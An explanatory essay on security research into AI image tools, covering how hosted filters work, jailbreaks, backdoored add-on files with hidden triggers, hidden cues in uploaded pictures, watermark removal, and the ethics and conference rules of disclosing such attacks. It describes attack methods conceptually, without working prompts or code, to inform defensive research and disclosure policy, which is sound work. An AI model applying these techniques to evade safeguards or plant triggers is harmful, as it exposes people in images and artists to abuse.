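# Researching and disclosing attacks on AI image tools: test payloads, access to live services, and the release of attack and defence code

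## How AI image tools are attacked, and what disclosure means

AI image tools are services and models that make or edit pictures from a written request, an uploaded picture, or both. Their providers forbid certain pictures, such as sexual images of children, and build safeguards to keep the tools from producing them. Security researchers in universities and companies attack those safeguards to find weaknesses before abusers do. But a description detailed enough to help a provider fix a weakness will often help an abuser exploit it too. How much it helps each of them depends on how the tool works and who controls it.

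### One request through a hosted service

Most people use image tools as hosted services, where the model runs on the provider's servers. The user types a prompt and gets a picture some seconds later. Several programs run between the prompt and the picture. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) describe how these programs are usually arranged in *Exposing the Guardrails*, a study of the filters around OpenAI's image model DALL·E.

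When a user asks for a picture, an input filter checks the request first. A simple filter rejects any request that contains a word on a blocklist. A more complex one converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close that is to known forbidden subjects. On some services, a language model then rewrites the request at greater length, because image models draw better from fuller descriptions. The language model can also refuse the request. DALL·E 3 has such a rewriting step, and Villa and colleagues inferred where the filters run relative to this step by timing the service's replies. The image model then draws the picture, and an output filter checks it, sometimes alongside the request, before the user sees it.

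The language model's role has grown since then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, describes a "thinking" mode that searches the web and adds detail to a short prompt while producing the final picture. The filters are now language models too. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, one checks each request against policy before the image model receives it. A second, trained to reason about the user's intent, inspects the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished picture. The checks also consider an uploaded picture together with the editing instruction, because the two can produce a malicious edit even when each seems harmless alone.

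OpenAI tested this arrangement on prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. With one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, the filters stopped 21.9%, and 1.09% gave the user a forbidden picture. For sexual content, only 10.4% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, and the filters stopped 89.1%. An attacker who wants nudity therefore has to get past the filters, whereas on most other subjects the image model itself usually produces something harmless. OpenAI warns that these shares of hostile prompts do not reflect how often such prompts occur in ordinary use.

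### Hosted services and open-weight models

A provider can change any of these layers for every user at once. OpenAI counts 4 billion images a week across its products (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), and a revised filter can apply to all of them as soon as the company switches it on. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated attacks on commercial image services, reports that providers have often patched their services to block hand-written prompts that used to work.

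The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The safety filter is then a separate program that the user can delete. Users can also retrain the model to remove restraints the developer built into it. If a researcher finds a flaw, the developer can publish a better version, but users don't have to install it.

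Withdrawing a model does not work well either, because everyone who already has the file can keep using it. In August 2024 the company Runway took down its download page for an older version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image model, on the file-sharing site Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had identified that version as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of code that it no longer maintained.

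A year later, users got around a much larger removal. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban image models built to reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users organised an archiving effort and more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

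Villa and colleagues argue that abusers still have reason to use hosted services, because the hosted models are better and come with hardware and ease of use that few individuals could match. A broken filter on a hosted service therefore gives less skilled abusers a stronger tool, at least until the provider repairs the filter.

### Four families of attack

The best-known attack is the jailbreak, an input that makes a tool produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is usually the user, who words a request so that it passes the filters but still gets the image model to draw the forbidden content. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes jailbreaks this way, along with a less familiar attack called the backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it draw a picture the attacker chose whenever a certain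 trigger appears in the prompt.

Backdoors matter because people now share models so freely. Many users of open-weight models download small add-on files that teach a base model a new style or character. An attacker can poison such a file before sharing it, and the victim is then the person typing the request. People share these files on sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, which Gorwa and Veale (2024) call model marketplaces in *Moderating model marketplaces*. Gorwa and Veale think these sites are unusually hard to police because a model both contains content and is a tool for making more of it. Their first example is a text model that a researcher trained on posts from 4chan's politics board and put on Hugging Face in 2022. Hugging Face had no content policy to cover the situation, so its staff worked out a response in public over the following days and eventually blocked access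 to the model. A poisoned add-on is even harder to catch because it can behave normally until someone types the trigger.

Attackers can also hide instructions in a picture that someone else finds and uploads to an image editor. *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification* (2026) is about visual bias injection, which means planting a faint cue that an editor picks up and strengthens. Better measurements exist for models that read pictures and answer in text. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to five such models. On most of them, the requests seldom succeeded alone or with an unrelated harmless picture, but pictures designed for the attack raised the success rate substantially. This shows that pictures can carry an attack past safeguards, but not how far the finding extends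 to tools that produce images.

The remaining family of attacks targets protections that people put into the pictures themselves. Some artists use programs such as Glaze and Nightshade to alter their work slightly before posting it, to spoil it as training material. Companies mark the output of their tools so that others can recognise it as AI-made. OpenAI, for instance, attaches a signed record of origin under an industry standard called C2PA and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. An attacker tries to remove the protection while keeping the picture. *When There Is No Decoder* (2025) tested watermarks against attackers who had no access to the program that reads them. The watermarks withstood basic attacks but failed against stronger ones, and the best of three added defences was still not acceptable by the paper's standard.

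### Method, payload and artifact

In all four families, it helps to separate an attack's method from its payload, which is what the attack does. Suppose a poisoned add-on file, advertised as making a model paint in watercolour, does so but also makes the model paint a green teapot whenever the prompt mentions a lighthouse. The method is whatever links the trigger, the lighthouse, to the picture, and the payload is the teapot. A researcher who demonstrates the file has a proof of concept that harms nobody, but the method may work just as well if a party slogan or a sexual image of a real person replaces the teapot. A proxy payload is a harmless target that stands in for a harmful one in this way.

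The distinction also matters when the researcher decides what to release. The poisoned file and the code that made it are attack artifacts, since either would let someone else carry out the attack. A program that scans add-on files for hidden triggers is a defence artifact. Companies release defence artifacts too. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announces a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material. Swapping in a harmless payload makes a demonstration safe to view but does much less to reduce the risk of releasing the code, because anyone who has the code can swap the harmful payload back in.

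### Full and coordinated disclosure

In the nineteenth century, locksmiths argued over whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade or tell the public. The same argument later arose in software security, where mailing lists became the main venue for full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw at once and without restriction. Supporters reasoned that customers cannot demand a repair for a flaw they have never heard of, and that without this demand a vendor has little reason to pay for the repair.

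In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, criticized the practice in an essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. The alternative that grew out of his criticism was first called responsible disclosure. Microsoft later asked people to say "coordinated disclosure" instead, and most now do. It means first telling whoever can fix a flaw, then telling the public after they have had time to act.

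Custom determines how long vendors get to fix a flaw before it is made public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives them 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which also reports flaws to vendors, gives 120. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is commonly seven days. The deadlines exist because some vendors would otherwise put off the repair indefinitely. Actual waits have ranged from about a week for one flaw in web certificates to seven months for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre. Some people who find flaws keep them secret, usually because they intend to use or sell them.

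### Why an image jailbreak is not quite a bug

These customs suit a flaw with an identifiable cause, such as a check that a programmer forgot. The vendor adds the check, and anyone can rerun the demonstration to see that it now fails. An image jailbreak seldom comes from a faulty line of code. The recent repairs that OpenAI lists are retraining the model that does the filtering, revising the policies it applies, and widening the monitoring. A retrained filter may stop the prompt that a researcher reported but miss a close variant, or start refusing innocent requests. Villa and colleagues also point out that a language model in the chain can refuse a prompt once and accept the identical prompt another time, so a single failed rerun does not prove that the provider has fixed anything.

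Then someone has to decide whether the attack worked at all. With ordinary software this is usually plain enough, because the demonstration either opens the locked file or it doesn't. With pictures a judge, human or automatic, must say whether each result breaks the rule. If the judge scores each of *n* attempts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the attack success rate is

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

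Researchers often compare attack success rates across studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons mean little. They liken them to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. For a comparison to be valid, the rates must estimate the same quantity, and the judges that decide whether each attack succeeded must be accurate.

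The same attack on the same image tool can have different success rates depending on whether a study counts pictures or prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues make three pictures from each prompt and count the prompt as a success if any of them breaks the rule. This is reasonable, since a real attacker would also try more than once. But if each picture had an independent 5% chance of breaking the rule, the success rate would be 5% per picture and about 14% (1 − 0.95³) per prompt.

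Human and automatic judgements of whether an image is harmful are also unreliable. Kharlapenko and colleagues had members of their own team label about 1,300 generated images, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 for hateful images. Automatic judges did worse, and they erred in opposite directions. On images from DALL·E 3, a common nudity detector called NudeNet found only 8% of the images that people had labelled explicit. InternVL2, a general model that reads images, found 79%, but people had let pass about two in three of the images it flagged. A vendor who receives a jailbreak report can therefore dispute whether there is anything to fix, and may be right.

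### Three decisions

Researchers who study attacks on AI image tools have to decide what to demonstrate, where to test it and what to publish. Making a tool produce a harmless image, such as a teapot, is safe, but a nudity filter would allow a teapot anyway, so the test may show nothing about the filter. Testing on a downloaded model doesn't affect anyone else's system, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found that attack methods tuned on a loosely filtered local model collapsed when they tightened the filter. Researchers can therefore learn whether deployed safeguards hold only by testing the live service, which has its owner's rules and other users. A published prompt that beats a hosted service may help abusers for only a few weeks if the provider acts on the report, while published code that attacks an open-weight model can keep working for as long as people keep copies of that model.

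## The theoretical case for and against publishing attacks

AI researchers have borrowed many of their reasons for publishing attacks from the older debate over disclosing software flaws. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), a classic defence of full disclosure, the security expert Bruce Schneier gives four justifications for publishing. Each rests on its own premises, so one can apply to image tools even if another does not.

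### Attackers will find the flaw anyway

Publishing a flaw does little harm if abusers would find it without help. Schneier thinks hackers have shown that they are good at finding secret flaws. For this argument to hold, though, abusers must also find the flaw before the provider repairs it, and those who find it must either share it widely or be the only abusers who matter.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication matters most to abusers of intermediate ability, who can apply a method but could not have discovered it. The most skilled can find a flaw themselves, and the least skilled cannot use a research paper. They call this intermediate range the "Goldilocks zone". The zone widens as the published material becomes easier to use. An explanation of why a filter fails mostly helps people with some technical skill, while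 a working prompt helps anyone who can paste text.

Researchers sometimes also defend publishing an attack by saying that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would have them disregard this, because everyone in the field could say the same about everyone else, and ask instead what decision they want the whole field to make.

Newer work has strengthened the "attackers already know" argument since 2020. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study how AI companies should release models that can find software flaws. They list three conditions for coordinated disclosure to work: attackers don't yet know the flaw, the vendor patches it faster than others rediscover it, and users install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an attack. AI makes all three harder to meet. Agents can now find the same flaw cheaply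 and independently, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. If that is right, attackers will more often know about a flaw already, but reporting it privately will also give defenders less time. Landolt and colleagues want AI companies to give defenders new models before everyone else gets them, and don't conclude that researchers should publish sooner.

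An attack's details can also be unknown even when its general form is well known. *ADVERSA* (2026) studied jailbreaks against text models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researcher did not notify the companies because the general tactics, such as presenting a request as academic work, were already in the literature, but left the exact prompts out of the paper because they could help abusers. If the exact wording would help abusers, they don't already have it. The companies may not have it either, which is a reason to send it to the companies.

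### Defenders need to know about it

The case for publishing an attack assumes that defenders don't know about the flaw, that they can do something with the knowledge, and that they need a publication to get it. The last assumption is doubtful for a hosted service, since a private message reaches the one party that can change the filter. But publication also reaches rival providers with similar filters and academics who build detectors. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing the security of AI systems, argues more broadly that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have good ones.

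Published attacks don't reliably lead to defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counts 644 papers about attacks and 518 about defences among those cited in 16 review articles on AI security and privacy, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers from the main computer vision conferences, the ratio was 4.64 to 1 at CVPR, 10 to 1 at ICCV and 17 to 1 at ECCV. Zhang attributes the imbalance to incentives, since an attack paper succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to survive many models and attackers who adapt to it.

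Attack papers often contain little for defenders. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Only 31% mentioned any countermeasures, and most of those were generic advice. Eight listed preparing defenders as a benefit of the work. The justification for publishing attacks on image tools is the same, though these papers were not about image tools.

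Zhang considers the reply that a field has to learn how its systems fail before it can protect them. Companies may also have unpublished defences, which a count of papers would miss. Zhang grants both points and does not want fewer attack papers. But if the imbalance belonged to an early stage of exploration, it should have shrunk as the field matured, and instead it widened between 2017 and 2022. The count can't show whether any particular attack paper did more good than harm, but it does suggest that researchers who justify an attack by saying it will lead to a defence should do some of the defensive work themselves.

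*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) derives a stricter test for tools from the principle of doing no harm. Makers should withhold a tool if it helps misuse significantly more than it helps defence. The paper acknowledges that this contradicts the hacker tradition of full disclosure. The test also answers the argument in *AVISE*, because a rule against releasing some tools does not stop researchers from releasing the rest.

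### Secrecy gives false comfort

Schneier argues that people cannot judge their own risk if others hide flaws from them. His argument assumes that people rely on the broken safeguard and would act differently if they knew it was broken. An artist who learns that a protection program fails can stop posting new work or post smaller copies, but someone whose holiday photographs are already online can do very little about a broken nudity filter on an image editor.

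Shevlane and Dafoe object that letting users "decide for themselves" about AI-written text leaves them with a problem if they have no good option, even if it sounds empowering. Constant warnings about fakes can also make people distrust true information.

One reply is that researchers can warn that a filter fails, and how often, without publishing the prompts that get past it. But Schneier writes that when researchers announced software flaws without details, vendors called the flaws "theoretical" and went on ignoring them.

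### Publicity forces repair

Schneier adds an economic reason to the old argument that vendors need pressure from customers. He argues that a software flaw mostly hurts users and does the vendor little harm until it brings bad publicity. In his account, vendors ignored private reports, dismissed vague announcements, and started fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details. This argument justifies publication only if the vendor cares about its reputation, can repair the flaw, and is unlikely to act on a private report.

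Microsoft's Scott Culp took the opposite view in his "information anarchy" essay. According to Schneier (2001) in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Culp claimed that everyone would be much safer if researchers kept the details to themselves and stopped arming hackers. A better objection is that coordinated disclosure puts most of the same pressure on vendors without exposing users to attack. Schneier agrees that coordinated disclosure is a good idea, but only as long as vendors know that full disclosure will follow if they do nothing.

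Economic theory supports giving vendors a deadline. Landolt and colleagues describe a model by Arora and colleagues in which the best policy is to wait long enough for the vendor to patch, but not so long that it has no reason to hurry. They also cite Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software. A vendor may therefore fix every published flaw and still sell a product with about as many flaws as before.

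### Why AI may differ from software

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a 2019 dispute over GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also drew on software security. Two master's students rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile. Another team released Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, on the grounds that attackers could build their own and defenders needed one to study. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that these arguments made sense for software but that nobody had shown they held for AI.

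"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" proposes comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can understand and apply it, and how much of the attack the publication supplies. It also depends on whether they can use defensive knowledge for attacks, for instance by practising evasion against a published detector. Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. The benefit to them also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to distribute.

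Software flaws do well on this test. A patch is often easy to write and removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The weakness let someone work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building.

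Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People identify each other by voice, and no vendor can patch that. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. They also expect large technology companies to be among the most likely to discover a relevant insight themselves, in which case the companies would learn little from its publication. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They consider only security, so a researcher might still publish for scientific progress or public scrutiny.

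Their examples are mostly of research that creates a new ability, such as writing convincing fake news. An attack on an image tool's safeguards is partly an ordinary software problem, since someone owns the filter and can change it. But the resulting harm is social, and repairing the filter doesn't remove a fake picture of a real person that is already circulating. The balance for or against publishing therefore depends on what kind of safeguard the attack defeats.

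### The balance in three image cases

A hosted image service is the case most like ordinary software, because a repair reaches every user at once. Attackers also have no copy of the repaired program to compare with the old one. A private report is enough to start the repair. Publication puts more pressure on the provider and informs other companies with similar filters, but publishing before the repair also gives people with no technical skill a working attack. Much of that risk disappears after the repair, though a retrained filter may miss close variants and other services may still have the weakness. These factors favour a private report first, followed by a paper that explains the weakness without including the working prompts.

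Software security researchers already withhold part of their work when they publish. The public release for *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders* (2026) includes anonymised results but leaves out the exploit instructions and patches while disclosure is pending. According to the paper, this limits how far others can rerun the study.

Whether to publish an attack on an open-weight image model depends on the attack. A prompt that gets past the safety filter is of little use to either abusers or defenders, because abusers can delete the filter. An easy new way to remove restraints that the developer trained into the model is more dangerous to publish, because it works on every copy already downloaded. Poisoned add-on files are different because the victims are users who want to avoid the attack, and the sites that host the files can scan them. Describing how such files behave would help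 those sites, but releasing the code that produces them would mostly help attackers who could not have written it.

Protected artwork already online resembles the master-key locks. A picture that an artist altered and posted last year still has last year's protection, and the artist cannot update copies that other people have saved. Publishing a way to strip the protection exposes all of those pictures permanently. A company that trains large models might well work out the method itself, but a hobbyist who wants to imitate one artist probably could not, and would gain the most from a ready-made program. Artists need to know that the protection fails so that they can decide what to post next, and its makers need enough detail to improve it, but neither group needs a public tool that removes it.

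### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a hosted image service has a flawed filter, and a few abusers already use the flaw to make 100 forbidden pictures a week (all numbers here are invented). If researchers publish the attack at once, other people join in and the total rises to 500 a week, but the embarrassed provider repairs the filter in 2 weeks. If they report it privately, misuse stays at 100 a week and the provider takes 8 weeks to repair the filter.

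Publication adds 400 pictures a week for 2 weeks, or 800 in all. It also ends the original misuse 6 weeks sooner, which prevents 600. Publishing at once therefore leads to 200 more forbidden pictures than a private report would. Write *a* for weekly misuse before publication, *b* for weekly misuse after it, and *T* for the number of weeks until the repair. Immediate publication is better when

a × (T_private − T_public) > (b − a) × T_public

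which simplifies to a × T_private > b × T_public. With the other numbers fixed, the answer flips if the provider would take more than 10 weeks to act on a private report. It also flips if abusers are already making more than 125 pictures a week.

| Invented assumption | Misuse added before the fix | Misuse prevented by an earlier fix | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pictures a week already, private repair in 8 weeks | 800 | 600 | Report privately |
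| Same, but private repair in 20 weeks | 800 | 1,800 | Publish at once |
| 200 pictures a week already, private repair in 8 weeks | 600 | 1,200 | Publish at once |
| No misuse yet, private repair in 8 weeks | 1,000 | 0 | Report privately |

The argument that "attackers already know" depends on how much misuse those attackers already cause compared with how much would be added by people who learn of the flaw from the publication. Publishing an attack is not harmless just because a few abusers already know the flaw.

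Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, get a similar reversal by changing how the vendor behaves. In their scenarios, attackers need 12 months to find a flaw themselves but only 3 to exploit a published one, and a patch takes 6 months to write. If the vendor starts work as soon as it gets a private report, users are never exposed, whereas publication exposes them for 3 months. If the vendor ignores private reports and silences the researchers by suing them, it starts on the patch only when the attacks begin, which exposes users for 6 months. Publication is then less harmful because it exposes them for 3.

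Publishing at a deadline can do more harm than waiting for a repair. In the image service example, suppose the researchers promise to publish after 13 weeks, roughly the customary 90 days, but the provider would take 20 weeks to make the repair. At the deadline, waiting would lead to another 700 pictures, while publishing would lead to 1,000. The researchers might still publish, because other providers will ignore future deadlines if nothing happens when one passes.

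Publishing an attack on old copies of an open-weight model adds misuse without speeding up a fix. The example also treats all forbidden pictures as equally bad and ignores what other providers might learn. Researchers seldom attempt even a rough comparison. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), a review of all 1,154 papers that the top security venues published in 2024, found that discussion of balancing harms and benefits was lacking.

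### The Menlo principles

Counting pictures leaves out who gets hurt and whether they had any say. For these questions, many security researchers turn to *The Menlo Report* (2012), a set of ethical guidelines that a working group wrote with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It takes three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report, which guides medical and behavioural research on people, and adds a fourth. Several security conferences now refer authors to the guidelines.

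Respect for Persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, normally by asking for their informed consent. The group extended this principle to people who are affected by the research but are not its subjects. In work on image tools, that includes a person in an uploaded photograph who has never used the tool.

Beneficence means avoiding harm and systematically assessing the probable harms and benefits for everyone involved. Researchers should weigh the risks to individuals against the benefits to society, so adding a publication to a researcher's CV doesn't count as a benefit. The group listed malicious actors among the stakeholders because they also read papers, and the harm they do with a result can outweigh its intended benefits.

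Justice means sharing burdens and benefits fairly. Publishing a flaw may burden the developers while helping malicious actors more than anyone else in the short term. The group called this calculation "a function of time", since attackers may exploit a flaw faster than others can fix it. With image tools, the people harmed by early publication are often artists or the people shown in fake pictures, who may never use the service that gets a better filter.

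Respect for Law and Public Interest means that researchers find out which laws and contracts apply, are open about their methods and results, and take responsibility for them. If the law conflicts with the public interest, researchers need an ethical justification for their actions and must accept the consequences.

The principles can conflict, because openness about methods favours publishing an attack in full, while avoiding harm may favour withholding part of it. *The Menlo Report* says researchers should make results available in a way that balances risks and benefits, but it gives no formula for doing so.

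### Weighing consequences and respecting rights

Kohno and colleagues, a team of security researchers and a moral philosopher, think many disagreements of this kind come from people using different ethical theories without noticing. A consequentialist judges an action by its results and chooses whatever leaves people best off overall. A deontologist considers the researcher's duties and other people's rights. In the Kantian version that Kohno and colleagues use, it is wrong to treat a person purely as a means to someone else's benefit, however large the benefit.

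Consequentialism and deontology give opposite answers about disclosure in some invented scenarios. In one, researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody can fix the flaw and, by assumption, nobody will ever exploit it. If patients hear about it, some will have the implant removed out of fear and lose years of life. A consequentialist would keep quiet, while a deontologist would tell the patients because they have a right to make an informed choice about their own bodies.

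A similar dilemma could arise with protected artwork. Suppose artists have posted 100,000 pictures protected by a program whose maker has closed down, and researchers discover how to strip the protection. No abuser would find the method unaided, but even an announcement without details would lead somebody to it within months. The researchers can stay silent or tell the public.

The researchers should stay silent if only consequences matter, because the pictures are safe as long as nobody else knows about the attack, and a warning would create the only danger it protected artists from. The argument from rights is that they should speak, because artists are entitled to know the facts when deciding whether to post new work, and are currently relying on a belief that the researchers know to be false.

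The argument from rights is less clear here than with the implant, because an announcement would also expose to attack pictures that artists have already posted and cannot take back. Kohno and colleagues accept that if disclosure leads to more attacks, a deontologist has to consider the rights of the people attacked. They avoid this problem in the implant case by setting the chance of an attack at zero.

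Small changes to the facts can remove the disagreement. If the program's maker were still in business and willing to improve it, both theories would favour telling the maker first. If abusers were already removing the protection on a large scale, silence would protect hardly anyone, and both theories would favour telling the artists. In practice, researchers often don't know which situation they are in. Kohno and colleagues add that even attackers who already know about a flaw might feel more comfortable using it once it is public.

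This uncertainty makes it easy to decide first and then pick the theory that fits the decision. Kohno and colleagues warn against this. They recommend that researchers work through both analyses before starting, publish their reasoning when the answers differ, and accept that sometimes they should not do the research at all.

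## What professional rules require and how researchers follow them

Security researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers can reject a paper because they consider the work unethical. USENIX, which runs one of the four leading security conferences, required every author at its 2026 Security Symposium to analyse the ethics of their work and publish the reasoning, which is much of what Kohno and colleagues recommend. Another of the four, the Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS), followed the same ethics policy in 2026. The policy applies directly to research on image tools, since USENIX lists jailbreaks and backdoors among the subjects it accepts.

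### The stakeholder analysis

Each USENIX paper needed an appendix of up to a page titled "Ethical Considerations". The organisers could reject a paper unread if the appendix was missing or had the wrong title. Unless the authors justified another approach, the appendix had to contain a stakeholder analysis. They had to list everyone the work might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team, and describe the effects on each of doing the research and of publishing it. They then had to state which harms they had reduced and which remained, and explain why they decided to go ahead with the research and to publish it.

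USENIX counts some violations of rights as harms even when they leave nobody visibly worse off, such as studying data that users expect to be private. If weighing harms against benefits favours one decision and respecting rights favours another, authors must explain their choice and are encouraged to justify any guesses about how likely each outcome is.

Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* for teams that have never done a stakeholder analysis. They distinguish direct stakeholders, such as the people who run the system under study, from indirect ones, who are affected later. They take their worked examples from their own papers to avoid blaming anyone else. In one example, about a program they built to find flaws in the networking software of small devices, the stakeholders include attackers, who could run the program on other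 manufacturers' software. The guide covers only the first step of identifying stakeholders and leaves researchers to weigh the consequences.

Part of an analysis might look like this for an invented study in which a team finds a way to get nude pictures past a hosted image editor's filter.

| Stakeholder | Effect of the testing | Effect of publication |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Pays for computing and for staff who investigate alerts | Has to repair the filter, perhaps under bad publicity |
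| People in photographs | None if the team uses generated faces | More fake nudes if abusers act before the repair |
| Team members who label the results | Hours of looking at disturbing pictures | Little |
| Abusers | None | A working attack, if the paper includes the prompts |
| Rival providers | None | A reason to check their own filters |

Using generated faces protects real people during the tests but not after publication, so the team needs to address each stage separately. USENIX also expects teams to protect their own members from harm and to make sure the most junior members can decide what is right for themselves.

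### When to report a flaw

USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw privately as soon as they discover it, because an attacker might find it independently and the repair cannot start until somebody reports it. Researchers who want to wait need a convincing argument that the delay is better for users or the public, so wanting to finish the paper first is unlikely to be enough. Reviewers may reject a paper if the researchers submitted it before reporting the flaw and have no such argument.

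Authors must also say whom they told about a flaw and what happened as a result. If the flaw affects many organisations, USENIX suggests reporting it through a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. That might suit a jailbreak that works on several image services.

USENIX doesn't require researchers to wait a set period, such as the customary 90 days, before publication. They may disclose a flaw to the public while their paper is still under review. Final papers for the first round of 2026 were due by 15 January, and USENIX publishes such papers after that deadline unless the authors request an embargo. An embargoed paper stayed offline until the conference opened on 12 August, which could give a provider nearly seven more months to retrain a filter.

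### Tests on live services

USENIX's rules for live systems cover services that give access to a model that outsiders cannot otherwise inspect, including most hosted image tools. Researchers must first consider how much of the provider's computing and staff time a test could use, whether it could damage the system, and how it could affect other users. They should reduce even small risks, for instance by running a smaller test or using a different method, even a harder one. They must then explain in the paper why the test was necessary and why any remaining risk was unavoidable.

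A team that wants to send 10,000 prompts to an image service would therefore have to explain why 500 would not be enough and why a downloaded model could not answer the question. On the second point, it could cite Kharlapenko and colleagues' finding that attacks tuned on a loosely filtered local model became much less effective under a tighter filter.

Testing a filter often means asking for pictures that the provider's terms forbid. USENIX does not reject a paper solely for breaching terms, but authors must at least have assessed the risks they run and concluded that the breach was appropriate in their circumstances. They may leave some or all of this justification out of the paper. That makes the rule much looser than the one for live systems, and readers may be unable to tell whether the authors broke the terms or why.

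### Precedent, review boards and the option of stopping

Authors cannot justify an experiment to USENIX by saying that someone else has already done a similar one. The two may differ in a way that matters, and repeating an experiment can be less useful once the answer is known. For example, the first demonstration that a nudity filter fails may justify the burden on the provider, but a fifth on the same filter may not.

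Approval from an institutional review board, the university committee that checks research on people, is also not enough. USENIX does not expect these boards to understand security research. In a well-known case that supports this view, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux, an open-source operating system, without their consent. According to *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, the researchers contacted their board only after advice during peer review, and the board decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after a public controversy.

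USENIX also asks authors and reviewers to accept that the right decision may be to abandon a study or leave a finished one unpublished. Researchers who discover afterwards that they caused harm should admit it and describe any steps they took to put it right. But USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then advise others how to avoid it.

### The open-science rule and its exception

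An author who decides to hold something back must still follow USENIX's open-science policy. USENIX introduced the policy for its 2025 conference, asking authors to make their results public or explain why they could not. In 2026 it also required authors to share their artifacts at submission so that reviewers could use them to judge the paper. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who fail to share face immediate rejection, even after their paper has been conditionally accepted.

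This policy is reasonable because nobody can check a reported attack success rate without the prompts or code behind it. But in a paper about a jailbreak, those prompts and code can be used to carry out the attack. Without an exception, researchers would have to either release a working attack or give up publishing the paper.

USENIX's instructions on artifacts let authors withhold them to stop people from using an attack before defences are in place, to comply with licensing restrictions, or to avoid harming people in a study. For example, authors might justifiably withhold exploits for flaws that have no patch yet. Authors must give their reasons when they submit, and the reviewers have to agree. If the reviewers don't accept the reasons, the authors must share the artifacts or the conference will reject the paper.

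The exception covers only the sensitive material. USENIX recommends that authors put this material in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, where they can control access, and publish everything else. If they also restrict harmless files, their paper loses its acceptance. In a jailbreak study, for example, authors might publish the scoring code and results but keep the working prompts in the restricted archive.

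The USENIX rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold something. It works well for a hosted service, because the reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the provider repairs the filter. It is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because nobody can repair the existing copies and the wait for defences could last forever. One could argue that waiting is then pointless and that the exception that allows withholding should not apply. USENIX set no date by which authors must release what they withheld.

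ACM CCS has a similar exception for attacks that would be dangerous if released too early. It encourages authors who cannot share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts so reviewers can still assess the method.

### Other conferences and the 2027 rules

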